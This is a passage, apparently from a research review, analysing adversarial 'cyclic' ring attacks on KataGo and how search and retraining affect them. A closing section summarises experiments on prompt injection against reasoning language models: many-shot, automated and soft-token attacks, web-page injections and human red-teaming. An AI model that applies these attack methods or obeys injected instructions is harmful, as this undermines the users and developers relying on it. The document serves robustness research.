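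The transformer fell for the trap too. The original adversary, with no further training, beat it in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits, and a version that the researchers trained further won most of its games at a much higher setting. Pelrine also beat it. The researchers conclude that convolution is not the root cause. That seems right, since the weakness appears without it, but the result leaves room for a broader version of Wu's idea. A transformer that rarely sees large rings in training could also learn a shortcut that fails on them. Rarity is probably at least part of the cause, because KataGo improved against the original adversary once Wu added a small share of ring positions to its training. More examples have not been a complete cure, however, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*

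### What the slow build-up contributes

In Pelrine's example, the bait group began 169 moves before KataGo's final mistake, and the encirclement began 115 moves before it. KataGo could have avoided the loss without foreseeing the whole plan. The ring was safe while White was building it, and a single defensive move would have been enough as late as move 189, when every stone of the trap was already on the board.

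The adversary's training history also suggests that a slow build-up is not enough on its own. About 40 per cent of the way through training, the adversary used a different method. It gave up most of the board to let KataGo build one very large group, usually not a ring, and left many single stones around it that KataGo could capture. KataGo then ran out of liberties. This trap also took a long time to prepare. It worked consistently when KataGo played without search, but almost never when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

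With the earlier method, KataGo could usually save its group, or the important part of it, right up until the capture, so even a modest search could find the danger in time. The adversary began to beat stronger searches consistently only near the end of its training, when it produced rings that were already beyond rescue several moves before the capture. In samples of its later wins, KataGo's group became impossible to save an average of fewer than ten moves before it was captured.

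The slow construction therefore creates a kind of position that KataGo rarely encountered in training and that its network evaluates incorrectly, whereas delaying sacrifices in chess push a loss past the search horizon. Searching 20 plies deeper midway through the construction would mostly reach positions with a more complete ring, which the network would also score as safe. Depth becomes important at the end, when the search has to get past those wrong scores and find the capture while KataGo can still prevent it.

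An attacker who understands this can try to make the final stretch longer. Pelrine deliberately left the stones surrounding the ring with plenty of liberties in his game against the transformer, so that the program would have to detect the danger early to save itself. In his ordinary game against JBXKata005, the ring was already beyond saving at move 189, when it still had several liberties, and he did not capture it until about move 237. Some of the moves in between may only have delayed the end, so a faster capture may have been possible. Even so, the program had to detect the danger well before the ring looked short of liberties.

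## How much search KataGo needs to see the trap

If KataGo loses its ring because the search stops too soon, more visits should prevent the loss. Wang and colleagues tested this by playing their adversary against KataGo's strongest network of 2022 with different amounts of search, up to ten million visits per move. They left out the patch against early passing in these games.

### Win rates up to ten million visits

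| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move, so KataGo searched more than 16,000 times as much in the last row. Wang and colleagues estimate that this network is already stronger than any human at somewhat more than 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as many visits in its games against professionals.

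More search helps KataGo, but slowly. Its win rate rose from under 3 per cent at 4,096 visits to 18 per cent at a million. The further gain at ten million is less certain, because the results at one million and ten million visits each come from only 50 games. The adversary won 82 per cent of games at a million visits (95 per cent confidence interval about 69 to 91 per cent) and 72 per cent at ten million (about 58 to 84 per cent). An appendix to the paper also gives the adversary's win rate at ten million visits as 76.7 per cent.

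To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers ran parts of the search in parallel, using 10 threads for a million visits and 1,024 for ten million. Parallel threads choose lines before they have each other's results, which usually makes a search weaker for the same number of visits. KataGo might therefore have won a few more games if it had made its ten million visits one at a time.

KataGo also won some games because the adversary made mistakes. The adversary lost 9 of the 50 games at a million visits. Pelrine found that in five of these, the adversary had trapped a ring and could have forced a win, but let the ring escape because it did not account for KataGo's search.

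Pelrine returned to the last winning position in each of these five games and had the adversary run a simulated KataGo search to predict the replies. The adversary found the right move in two of the five positions with 10 simulated visits per prediction, and in all five with 100,000. If it had gone on to win those games, its win rate at a million visits would have been 92 per cent. Part of the apparent benefit of search is therefore due to the adversary predicting a searching opponent badly.

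The adversary evidently does not win by looking further ahead than KataGo. Against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, it did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own, and going beyond 600 may have hurt.

### Attacks that search does stop

A very small search stopped Wang and colleagues' first adversary, which won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Using 200 visits, the adversary won all 160 test games against KataGo without search, but only 15.3 per cent of games when KataGo had 8 visits. When the adversary simulated KataGo's search correctly, it won 87.8 per cent at 8 visits and 8 per cent at 16. It could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more.

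KataGo's network misjudged these positions about as badly as it misjudges rings. In 250 sampled games without search, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last stone, it estimated its winning chance at above 99.5 per cent in every game and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

The important difference is how soon a search can correct the error. Two passes end the game, so a search needs to look only two plies ahead to reach a position where the rules decide the result. With a ring, the search must look several moves further, and the network gives a wrong score at nearly every one.

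However, the passing adversary trained only against opponents without search, while the cyclic adversary trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits. More training might have helped the passing attack work against more search, but the game would still have ended within two plies of KataGo's pass.

Even crude attacks can beat KataGo's network when it plays without search. A program that played random legal moves along the edge of the board won 45 per cent of its games as White against the unpatched KataGo. Neither this program nor the other simple ones tested worked well once KataGo had four visits.

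An attack on AlphaZero falls somewhere in between. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues trained adversaries against versions of AlphaZero that played Go with 800 visits per move. As in the attack on KataGo, each adversary's search predicted its opponent's moves from the opponent's policy network. The adversaries won roughly 20 per cent of games against one version and 40 per cent against another. The more exploitable version was the stronger player and won about 77 per cent of the games between the two.

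Timbers and colleagues then started AlphaZero at one visit and increased the number in stages to 800. They report that this raised the adversary's results to around 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues read the published curves as showing that the adversary won 90 per cent of games against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent at 800 visits.

On that reading, 800 visits cut the attack's win rate by 25 points, whereas 4,096 visits cut the cyclic adversary's by less than 3. The comparison is rough because the two victims are different programs. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero at 800 visits plays between the level of the world's top 300 humans and slightly above the best. We also can't tell from the win rates whether the attack relied on misjudged positions or on mistakes that a short search could find.

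### The last chance to save the ring

A falling win rate does not prove that KataGo judges rings better when it searches more. Wang and colleagues name three other possible reasons:

- The adversary predicts KataGo's moves less accurately when KataGo searches more.
- KataGo with a large search is unlike the opponents in the adversary's training.
- KataGo may simply build fewer rings. The paper compares this to a person who hates mushrooms and is therefore less likely to eat a poisonous one, however poor their judgement of mushrooms.

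To remove some of these influences, the researchers tested KataGo on fixed positions. They used games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an older version of the adversary that had trained against at most 256 visits. In each of ten such games, Pelrine found the last position where KataGo could still have won with best play by both sides. KataGo then searched that position again with more visits.

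Pelrine chose positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear. In many others, KataGo can make a threat that the adversary has to answer, which postpones the decision without changing it. These threats still appeared in the results, and the table counts them separately. Its last column covers six more positions in which the adversary captured the ring only three moves after KataGo's mistake.

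| Visits | Ten positions: winning move | Ten positions: postponing move | Ten positions: losing move | Six three-move traps: winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

With about 300 times the original search, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions and in five of the six. This shows that more search helps KataGo find the right move, because these searches all start from a ring that already exists, so neither a tendency to avoid rings nor the adversary's predictions can explain the improvement.

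The improvement was not perfectly steady. In one of the ten positions, KataGo chose a winning move at 50,000 visits, a postponing move at 100,000 and a winning move again at 250,000. The search is partly random and the test did not account for this, so a few entries might change if someone repeated the test. The sample is also small, and Pelrine's preference for clear positions may have made the task easier or harder than in a typical game.

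The researchers reran KataGo on the one unsolved three-move trap with larger search budgets. It still chose the losing move with one million visits, but chose the right one with 2.5 million and 10 million.

They then took five positions from randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. Each position was again KataGo's last chance to win. With a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five. If ten million visits take over an hour, a billion would take more than four days per move at the same speed.

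These five positions are harder than average because they come only from games that KataGo lost with a million visits, which leaves out every trap that a search of that size avoids. Five failures in five attempts are also statistically compatible with a true failure rate as low as about one half. And a KataGo that used a billion visits throughout might have played differently earlier and never reached these positions. Even so, a thousand times as much search did not correct any of the five mistakes. Wang and colleagues conclude that search alone is unlikely to remove the weakness without revolutionary progress in hardware.

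### Deeper traps against deeper searches

KataGo solved most of the first group of positions with half a million visits, but none of the last five with a billion. One likely reason is that the older adversary set shallower traps.

Wang and colleagues measured how far ahead KataGo would have to look by counting the moves from its last chance to win until the adversary captured the ring. Go players count each stone as a move, so one move here is one ply. They assumed that the adversary captured as quickly as possible, because in a real game it may wait once the ring can't escape, and KataGo may resign before the capture. They included the delaying moves that KataGo played but not others it could have played. Counting every possible delay would have added many moves that hardly affected the search, while counting none would have left out some that did.

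Researchers compared 25 of the older adversary's wins against the low-search KataGo with 25 of the final adversary's wins against KataGo at ten million visits. Both samples were random, except that they replaced one game that had an abnormally complicated ko fight.

| | Low search | Ten million visits |
|---|---|---|
| Average moves-to-capture | 6.36 | 8.36 |
| Standard deviation | 2.87 | 2.69 |
| Games with three moves-to-capture | 6 | 0 |

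A t-test gives p = 0.0143, so a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 70 such comparisons if the true averages were equal. The size of the difference is much less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 3.6 moves.

The test also doesn't show whether the adversary had learned to set deeper traps or KataGo's larger search had avoided the shallow ones. Either would raise the average among the games the adversary won. Wang and colleagues recognise the second possibility, a selection effect, but argue that it can't be substantial because the adversary still won 76.7 per cent of the games.

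That seems too strong. If all the games KataGo won at ten million visits had involved three-move traps, the average over all games would have been about 7.1, which would remove more than half of the two-move difference. This assumption is extreme, but it shows that a sizeable selection effect is possible even with a win rate of 76.7 per cent.

Games from different stages of training are separate evidence that the adversary learned to set deeper traps. Pelrine examined five games against each of four versions of KataGo, at intervals of about a tenth of the adversary's training. Early on, he could recognise no consistent strategy, and when the adversary won, the capture usually came soon after KataGo's mistake. By the halfway point the adversary was mostly making rings, but these did not yet beat KataGo when it used larger searches.

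Pelrine hypothesizes that these early rings left too few moves between the mistake and the capture. The attacks that succeeded against KataGo at 4,096 visits seemed to need at least three such moves. The deeper traps appeared in roughly the last tenth of the adversary's training.

The training schedule favoured traps that were harder for KataGo to detect. Once KataGo began to search, the adversary had to win 75 per cent of its games before it moved on to an opponent with more visits. Traps that the new opponent could detect no longer won, so they stopped earning a reward. The adversary could therefore learn the less visible traps without representing depth explicitly.

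The adversary became strong against KataGo at 4,096 visits well before its training ended. A version trained with 4.7 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo won 64.6 per cent of its games at that setting. The win rate rose to 94 per cent at 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computation, and the final version, at 14 per cent, won 95.7 per cent. The second half of the adversary's training therefore added little at 4,096 visits. It probably helped mainly against larger searches, though the paper doesn't report how the earlier version would have done against them.

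### How a billion visits can miss a nearby loss

Monte Carlo tree search can miss a loss eight or nine moves away, even in a search of a billion positions, because of how it selects which moves to explore. The toy case below illustrates this with invented numbers, not measurements of KataGo.

In the rule Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n), set c to 1. One move looks best and has received nearly all the visits, so its bonus is close to zero. Another move has a P of 0.001, and its Q is 0.05 lower. The search visits this unlikely move only if the bonus makes up for the gap:

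0.001·√N / (1 + n) > 0.05, which means 1 + n < 0.02·√N.

When N is ten million, √N is about 3,162, and the unlikely move gets about 60 visits. When N is a billion, it gets about 630. A hundred times as much search therefore gives the move only ten times as many visits.

Suppose the refutation needs a second unlikely move straight after the first, with the same P and the same gap. Until the search visits this move, n is 0 and the bonus is 0.001·√N, where N now counts only the visits that got past the first move. The bonus exceeds 0.05 only when N is above 2,500. The search has made only 60 or 630 visits there, so it never tries the second move.

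| Total visits | Visits to the first unlikely move | Visits to the second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | about 60 | 0 |
| 1 billion | about 630 | 0 |
| 16 billion | about 2,500 | about to receive its first |

KataGo would need about 6 × 10^23 total visits before it first explored a third unlikely move in a row. Each extra unlikely move roughly squares that number, much as in the artificial tree that Coquelin and Munos built.

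If 80 per cent of the visits at each position continue down the main line, as in the ladder estimate, a billion visits take the search about 93 plies down that line without ever trying the second move of the other line.

The numbers depend heavily on the assumed gap. If it is 0.01 instead of 0.05, about 3,160 of a billion visits go to the first unlikely move and four or five to the second, but still none to a third. Gaps that small are plausible when KataGo is far ahead, because many moves then have a winning chance of about 99 per cent. The toy case also keeps Q fixed. In a real search, a visit that uncovers the danger changes Q and leads to more visits, so the search can speed up once it has found the right line.

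As long as the network scores the ring as safe, the adversary's moves to fill its liberties look wasted, and so do KataGo's moves to defend it. The policy network learned to imitate searches that relied on the same kind of evaluation, so it probably gives these important moves a low P. Averaging adds to the delay, because KataGo has many replies elsewhere on the board that the network also scores as safe, and the search has to refute each plausible one.

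Without the network's guidance, a search would have to try every move, which takes too many positions if the trap is long. At around move 190, about 170 points are still empty. If the adversary captures three moves after KataGo's mistake, the search has to cover four plies, including the mistake. With ideal alpha-beta pruning, this takes about 58,000 positions. A capture after seven moves requires eight plies and about 1.7 billion positions, and a capture after nine requires about 280 billion. KataGo can find the longer traps only if its network directs the visits to the right moves.

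The short traps are more surprising, because KataGo missed one of the three-move traps even with a million visits. A well-ordered search of every line could cover four plies with about 58,000 positions. Such a search would still need an evaluation function that detects the capture of a large group, but a simple count of stones would do that. KataGo must therefore have used its visits on the wrong lines.

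### What sets the effective horizon

This suggests that KataGo's search horizon varies with its network's evaluation of the moves. The search may go dozens of plies deep along moves the network rates highly, but only one or two along moves it rates as pointless.

With 500,000 visits, KataGo solved 13 of the 16 positions, more than it solved with 1,600, so search can sometimes overcome the network's error. The error raises the number of visits KataGo needs, but often not beyond what a strong computer can provide.

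Distance alone doesn't explain the results either. All six short traps ended in a capture after three moves, yet KataGo solved two of them with 50,000 visits and needed more than a million for another. The short traps were also no easier than the other ten positions, five of which KataGo solved with 50,000 visits, though the samples are too small to show that the short traps were harder.

This pattern would arise if KataGo's evaluation made some refutations harder for the search to find than others. It might also arise if some positions offer more reasonable moves than others. Wang and colleagues thought that the positions from the ten-million-visit games were more complex, had more potential moves, and were further from the capture. The billion-visit failures could therefore have several causes at once.

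If the evaluation sets the horizon, KataGo should visit the decisive line far less often in the positions it fails to solve than in those it solves, even when the capture is the same number of moves away. Wang and colleagues report only KataGo's final choice of move, so their results can't show whether this happens.

Another test is to keep the search the same and change the network. The networks that Wu retrained with ring positions beat the original adversary with far less search than the 2022 network needed to win even a quarter of its games. This supports the idea that the evaluation matters more than the number of visits, although a retrained network still lost 56 per cent of its games at 65,536 visits to a new adversary that built larger rings, according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*

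## Retrained Go networks under more search

After retraining, KataGo hardly needs to search to beat the original adversary. Its May 2023 network won 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games against that adversary without any search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page on the attack project's website. If KataGo's search missed the trap because of a wrong evaluation, then a moderate search should protect a network that has learned about rings. This protection works well against attacks the network has trained on, but much less well against new ones.

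### Training against the trap

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* The first was KataGo's own training, in which Wu has started a small share of games from positions with rings since December 2022, at first 0.08 per cent and later a few tenths of a per cent. The second was nine rounds of attack and defence, in which the researchers trained a copy of KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved copy. The third was the transformer program that Pelrine also beat.

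In the nine-round defence, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against a frozen adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. After each round, it could usually beat that adversary and all the earlier ones with 16 visits per move. It still often lost with very small searches. In the last round, KataGo won about 97 per cent of its training games at 300 visits. Its win rate at 8 visits rose from 49 to 74 per cent during that round.

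### New attacks against more search

The researchers then trained new adversaries against the hardened networks. All but one of the new attacks use rings:

- atari-adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari, where KataGo could capture them.
- stall-adversary passes on its first few moves.
- continuous-adversary trained against a series of KataGo networks as Wu's project released them.
- big-adversary gets KataGo to build a larger, oblong ring.
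- a9 is the adversary from the ninth round of attack and defence.

The table shows their win rates with 600 visits per move. The last column estimates how much each doubling of the victim's visits reduced the adversary's odds (its wins per loss). A win rate of 75 per cent gives odds of 3 to 1. The estimate assumes a steady decline between the two measurements.

| Adversary | Victim | Smaller search | Larger search | Fall in odds per doubling |
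|---|---|---|---|---|
| atari-adversary | Nine-round network | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 | 79% |
| stall-adversary | Nine-round network | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 83% |
| continuous-adversary | KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 33% |
| big-adversary | KataGo, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 19% |
| a9 | Nine-round network | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 16% |
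| Original adversary | KataGo, 2022 | 97.3% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million | 21% |

Gift-adversary, the attack that doesn't use a ring, won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but its win rate fell steeply beyond 1,024 visits. ViT-adversary, trained against the transformer, still won 78 per cent of its games at 65,536 visits.

More search therefore stops some new attacks quickly and others very slowly. Big-adversary's win rate falls about as slowly as the original attack's did against the network before retraining. If big-adversary's odds of winning kept falling at the same rate, KataGo would need about two billion visits per move to hold the attack to a 5 per cent win rate.

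On a rough comparison, retraining helped about as much as a 2,400-fold increase in search. The May 2024 network lost 75 per cent of its games to big-adversary at 4,096 visits, whereas the 2022 network needed ten million visits to achieve a similar result against the original adversary, losing 72 per cent. The true benefit of retraining is probably smaller, because the researchers stopped training big-adversary while it was still improving.

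The attacks that fade do not seem to depend on searching more than the victim. Against a victim using 512 visits, atari-adversary, stall-adversary and gift-adversary won between 13 and 29 per cent of their games without searching at all. When they used 64 visits themselves, they won between 55 and 91 per cent.

### Traps that close within a few moves

In the gift attack, KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to recapture one stone, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position. One of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life, and KataGo loses.

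*Beyond the Board* announced these results, and a reader suspected that the gift and atari attacks worked by pushing the collapse too many moves ahead for the search to see. A KataGo developer replied in the discussion thread that the gift attack involves no horizon effect. The whole trap takes two or three moves, and both the policy and value outputs miss it. The network's predictions in these positions don't change when the repetition rule changes. The developer's best guess is that the network learned in training to ignore the rule, because it rarely matters and similar shapes are usually harmless.

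Atari-adversary's trap also closes quickly. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring with several bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap of two empty points, and its owner can answer any attempt to cut it, as in Wang and colleagues' hand-built position. At the end, the adversary threatens to cut one of the joints. In the example the researchers show, KataGo connects the joint and fills its own last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the adversary's stones in atari instead.

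A full search of two plies would reach that capture, yet the nine-round network, searching with 512 visits per move, lost 81 per cent of its games to this adversary. So the trap cannot have been beyond the search's reach. Either the policy network directed too few visits to the saving moves and the capture, or the value network evaluated the positions that followed incorrectly. A few thousand visits overcame this problem in most games.

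Pelrine's attempts to copy the attacks by hand suggest another reason why the gift attack weakens with more search. He succeeded against the December 2023 network without search, but several attempts failed at 256 and 512 visits. The attack requires KataGo to rate the gift highly enough to play it without searching the follow-up closely. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those instead. If there are none, its search predicts that the adversary will accept the gift and is more likely to find the danger. The attacker therefore has to balance the value of moves across the whole board, which gets harder as KataGo searches more.

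A ring attack doesn't need this balance, because the less KataGo searches around the ring, the better for the attacker. The capture can also come much longer after the deciding mistake. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt at the big-adversary strategy, partly by giving his surrounding stones plenty of liberties.

Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat KataGo at 512 visits by copying continuous-adversary. In the game he won, his final threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have made KataGo less likely to search for the danger to the ring. KataGo chose the same losing move when it searched that position with 4,096 visits. Pelrine thinks an attacker could also threaten two groups at once, so that KataGo would have to look far ahead to see that it can't save both.

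### Comparing an attack with ordinary play

Tseng and colleagues define inference-compute robustness as how fast a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program uses more computation per move. For a set of possible adversaries, they take the slowest of these rates. A program that scores well can correct its own mistakes if it has more time to check them.

To judge whether a given rate is slow, the researchers also play the program against a copy of itself, increasing the program's visits while keeping the copy's fixed. Each side wins about half the games when their visits are equal, and the copy's win rate falls as the program searches more. The measure uses the slowest rate over all opponents, so if the copy counts as an opponent, the program's score can't be higher than its rate against the copy.

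Each hardened program needs more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself. The researchers conclude that none of the three defences is strongly robust in this sense, although they are fairly robust against atari-adversary and gift-adversary.

Their definition concerns how fast the win rate changes, but staying above the baseline also depends on where an adversary starts. An adversary that wins 97 per cent of its games against a small search can stay above the baseline through large increases in search, even if its odds fall as quickly as the copy's. The odds in the table better separate the rate of decline from the starting point. They suggest that the odds of big-adversary and a9 fall slowly with more search, while those of atari-adversary fall faster.

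Neither comparison can show how far ahead the program would have to look. Extra visits can gain small advantages all over the board against a copy of KataGo, which plays sound Go. Most of those gains don't matter against a ring attack, because KataGo is already far ahead and needs to find one danger. A slow decline in the adversary's win rate could mean that the capture is distant, that the network misjudges the ring badly, or both. The adversary may also predict a searching opponent less accurately, as it did against the 2022 network.

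The fast declines of gift-adversary and atari-adversary fit the idea that more search fixes short traps first. But the paper doesn't give the average number of moves to capture for any of its new ring attacks, so it doesn't establish that big-adversary and a9 withstand more search because their traps are deeper. An investigator could check this by repeating Wang and colleagues' tests from the last position in which KataGo could still win.

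Tseng and colleagues examined one fixed position containing a ring of stones, built by hand on an 11 by 11 board, in which Black was winning. The transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 per cent with 512 visits, but only 6.5 per cent with 2,048. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White was 1.7 per cent even at 512. Four times as much search corrected a serious error about the ring, but a search on a full-sized board has many more moves to consider and the capture may be further away, so it could need far more visits to do the same.

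### What an attack costs after retraining

The researchers measure training in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of work by one V100, an older data-centre processor. They estimate that KataGo's 2022 network took about 21,700 GPU-days to train and the original adversary about 2,200, or 10 per cent as much. The table compares the later attacks with their victims. Each adversary's total includes the GPU-days used to train the earlier adversary it started from.

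| Adversary | Total GPU-days | Share of the victim's cost |
|---|---|---|
| gift-adversary | 1,865 | 6% |
| continuous-adversary | 4,476 | 13% |
| big-adversary | 3,671 | 9% |
| atari-adversary | 1,401 | 5% |
| a9 | 7,337 | 26% |

These totals do not show that a new attack required much compute after retraining. An attacker who already had a ring adversary from 2023 needed only 293 more GPU-days to produce big-adversary, about 0.7 per cent of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. Repairing KataGo also took little compute. In February 2024, Wu added positions from continuous-adversary and gift-adversary to its training. By May, continuous-adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65 to 3 per cent, and gift-adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, but big-adversary later used another kind of ring.

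The nine-round experiment gives better evidence that retraining increases the compute an attacker needs. The attacks took 5,114 GPU-days and the defences 282, so finding a new attack took about 18 times as much compute as learning to stop it. The last adversary, a9, also benefited from the eight adversaries before it. The two adversaries trained without them, atari-adversary and stall-adversary, stopped improving at a win rate of only about 5 per cent at 4,096 visits. This is an improvement on the 2022 network, which the original adversary soon learned to beat at much higher visit counts.

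Atari-adversary's stalled progress doesn't prove that the nine-round network is safe. The original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked against large searches. The researchers say they can't predict whether more training would have given atari-adversary a similar breakthrough. The nine-round network already has a known weakness at high visits, which a9 exploits.

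KataGo's December 2023 network has the same weakness as the nine-round network. At 4,096 visits, a9 won 36 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network despite never having trained against it. The two networks were trained on different examples of rings, and both still misjudged the rings that a9 set up.

In the *Beyond the Board* thread, the KataGo developer explains that rings come in too many varieties. A ring can be large or small, with or without an eye, and the group inside it can be alive or dead. Either the ring or the group inside may be in a race with other stones, and each combination can require different play. What the network learns from ordinary races doesn't carry over well enough to all these cases. An adversary needs to find only one variety that the network gets wrong.

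This would explain why search protects KataGo from familiar rings but not reliably from new ones. The search can stop and choose a defence a few moves into a line if the network recognises the danger there. Otherwise it has to continue until the capture or until the ring looks more familiar. A few hundred extra training positions of one type may therefore reduce the search needed against that type by millions of visits, but by very few against another.

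In ordinary play at 4,096 visits, the final nine-round network was about 107 Elo points weaker than the 2022 network, though still far stronger than any human. Some of this gap may come from simplifications the researchers made to the training rather than from the ring games.

### Mixing convolution and attention

Although the transformer failed, a different mix of network parts might still judge rings better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks to combine information from nearby and distant parts of the board.

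For full-sized Go, a ten-block ResTNet and an ordinary ten-block convolutional network were trained on one million games between strong human players. The test positions came from 24 of the original adversary's games, at points where a ring had already formed, and each network played 30 games against that adversary from each position. The adversary won 70.44 per cent of the games against the convolutional network and 23.91 per cent against ResTNet.

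ResTNet also predicted more accurately who would own the ring's points at the end of the game. The prediction for each point runs from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and the average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 1. The convolutional network was therefore confidently wrong about many rings, while ResTNet was slightly worse on average than always predicting 0. ResTNet could still defend most of the positions, since a player may find a good move without predicting the final owner of every point.

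Ju and colleagues found a similar improvement on ladders. They froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict whether the stones would escape. Counting uncertain answers as wrong, its accuracy was 59.15 per cent with the convolutional network and 80.01 per cent with ResTNet. This suggests ResTNet's internal calculations contain more usable information about distant stones.

These results are good evidence that network design affects how well a program judges long patterns, but weaker evidence that changing the design protects against attacks. The adversary had trained against KataGo and did not adapt to ResTNet. KataGo's retrained networks did even better against that same adversary, and new attacks still beat them. The experiment changed only the network, so it doesn't show whether ResTNet gains more from extra search. Both networks learned from human games, and a ResTNet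 trained by self-play might develop different weaknesses.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The May 2024 network appears to be the latest one against which anyone has published a newly trained attack. KataGo released its first networks with a larger design that same month, but the researchers did not test them because that would have required more engineering work. The win rates above therefore describe KataGo as it was in 2024, and a current network could do better or worse.

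KataGo's training has continued since then. Its training site reported in April 2025 that version 1.16.0 had begun to record additional training data. According to KataGo's notes for that version, the new data include the predicted winning chance and score after each move the search examined. Later networks could learn from these predictions. The release notes for version 1.16.5, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), announce experimental support for training transformers, which the main playing program could not yet run. The newest version by late August 2026 was 1.18.1, according to a release page for KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*.

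In October 2025, KataGo gained an experimental feature, switched off by default, for handling missed moves. When a user follows a line and a deeper search finds a move KataGo had overlooked, the program saves the result. If the user then steps back to an earlier position, KataGo is much more likely to find that move from there. This could help someone studying a lost game locate the point where KataGo should have defended its ring. During a game, however, KataGo can't take moves back, so finding the danger later helps only if there is still time to escape.

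## Extended reasoning in language models under attack

Language models can also use more computation before answering. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a reasoning model generates text that works through the request before it writes its answer. Developers can let this extended reasoning run longer, much as KataGo's users can raise the number of visits. Researchers have tested whether the extra reasoning protects a model from people trying to trick it, and found that this depends heavily on the kind of attack.

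### How reasoning differs from game search

A game program has an exact copy of the rules, so it can compute which position follows from each move. A language model has no equivalent simulator for a conversation. It can write a guess about what the user will ask next, but the same network writes both the guess and the answer, and nothing checks the guess.

Game search works systematically through an opponent's possible replies. A language model has no list of replies to search, because a user can type anything. Its chain of reasoning is a single sequence of text, and although the model may raise an objection and turn back, no rule makes it do so. Developers can generate several chains and take a vote, which adds variety but doesn't produce a tree of moves and replies.

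Search in Go and extended reasoning in language models differ most in how errors of judgment can be corrected. When KataGo's network scores a doomed ring of stones as safe, a long enough search reaches the capture, and the rules of Go determine the result regardless of the network's score. A conversation rarely contains a check that certain. If a language model misjudges a request as harmless, its further reasoning comes from the same network that made the mistake. Some tasks are exceptions, because a sum has one right answer and a program either runs or fails.

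### OpenAI's experiments

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at different levels of reasoning effort. They did not train the models to resist these attacks.

Their main test leaves no doubt about who won. The prompt tells the model to ignore everything between two markers and then solve a maths problem. The attacker controls the text between the markers and tries to make the model answer 42, or the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The researchers used three kinds of attack:

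- A many-shot attack fills the attacker's space with examples of the wrong behaviour.
- An automated attacker, itself a reasoning model, makes up to 25 attempts and gets feedback on each failure.
- A soft-token attack uses access to the model's weights to optimise the numbers that represent the attacker's text. Ordinary users can't do this.

Longer many-shot attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed length their success rate approached zero as the model reasoned for longer. More reasoning also helped in nearly all the soft-token tests, although an attacker with enough soft tokens still did well at every level of reasoning the researchers tried. When the model had to answer a question from a web page into which the attacker had inserted instructions, the attacks' success rate also fell to zero in most settings.

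When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, the first small increases in reasoning made the attack succeed more often. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that with very little reasoning the model could not work out what the attacker wanted. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect the model's lack of ability. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, found the same effect in reasoning models compressed to run more efficiently. Fewer attacks succeeded against the compressed models, largely because the models tried to comply and failed.

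OpenAI also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of effort, without telling them which level they faced. They looked for 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
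| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level took about twice as many attempts to break as the lowest. The middle column probably overstates the benefit, because level 1 was tested only on prompts that had succeeded against higher levels, and level 5 only on prompts that had succeeded against lower ones.

None of these tests requires the model to look ahead. Zaremba and colleagues print one chain of reasoning from a many-shot attack. In it, the model writes that all the examples answer 42, raises the option of doing the same, returns to the instruction to ignore them, and multiplies 66 by 53. The extra reasoning helped the model interpret the prompt, which already contained everything it needed. The chain does not predict the attacker's next move.

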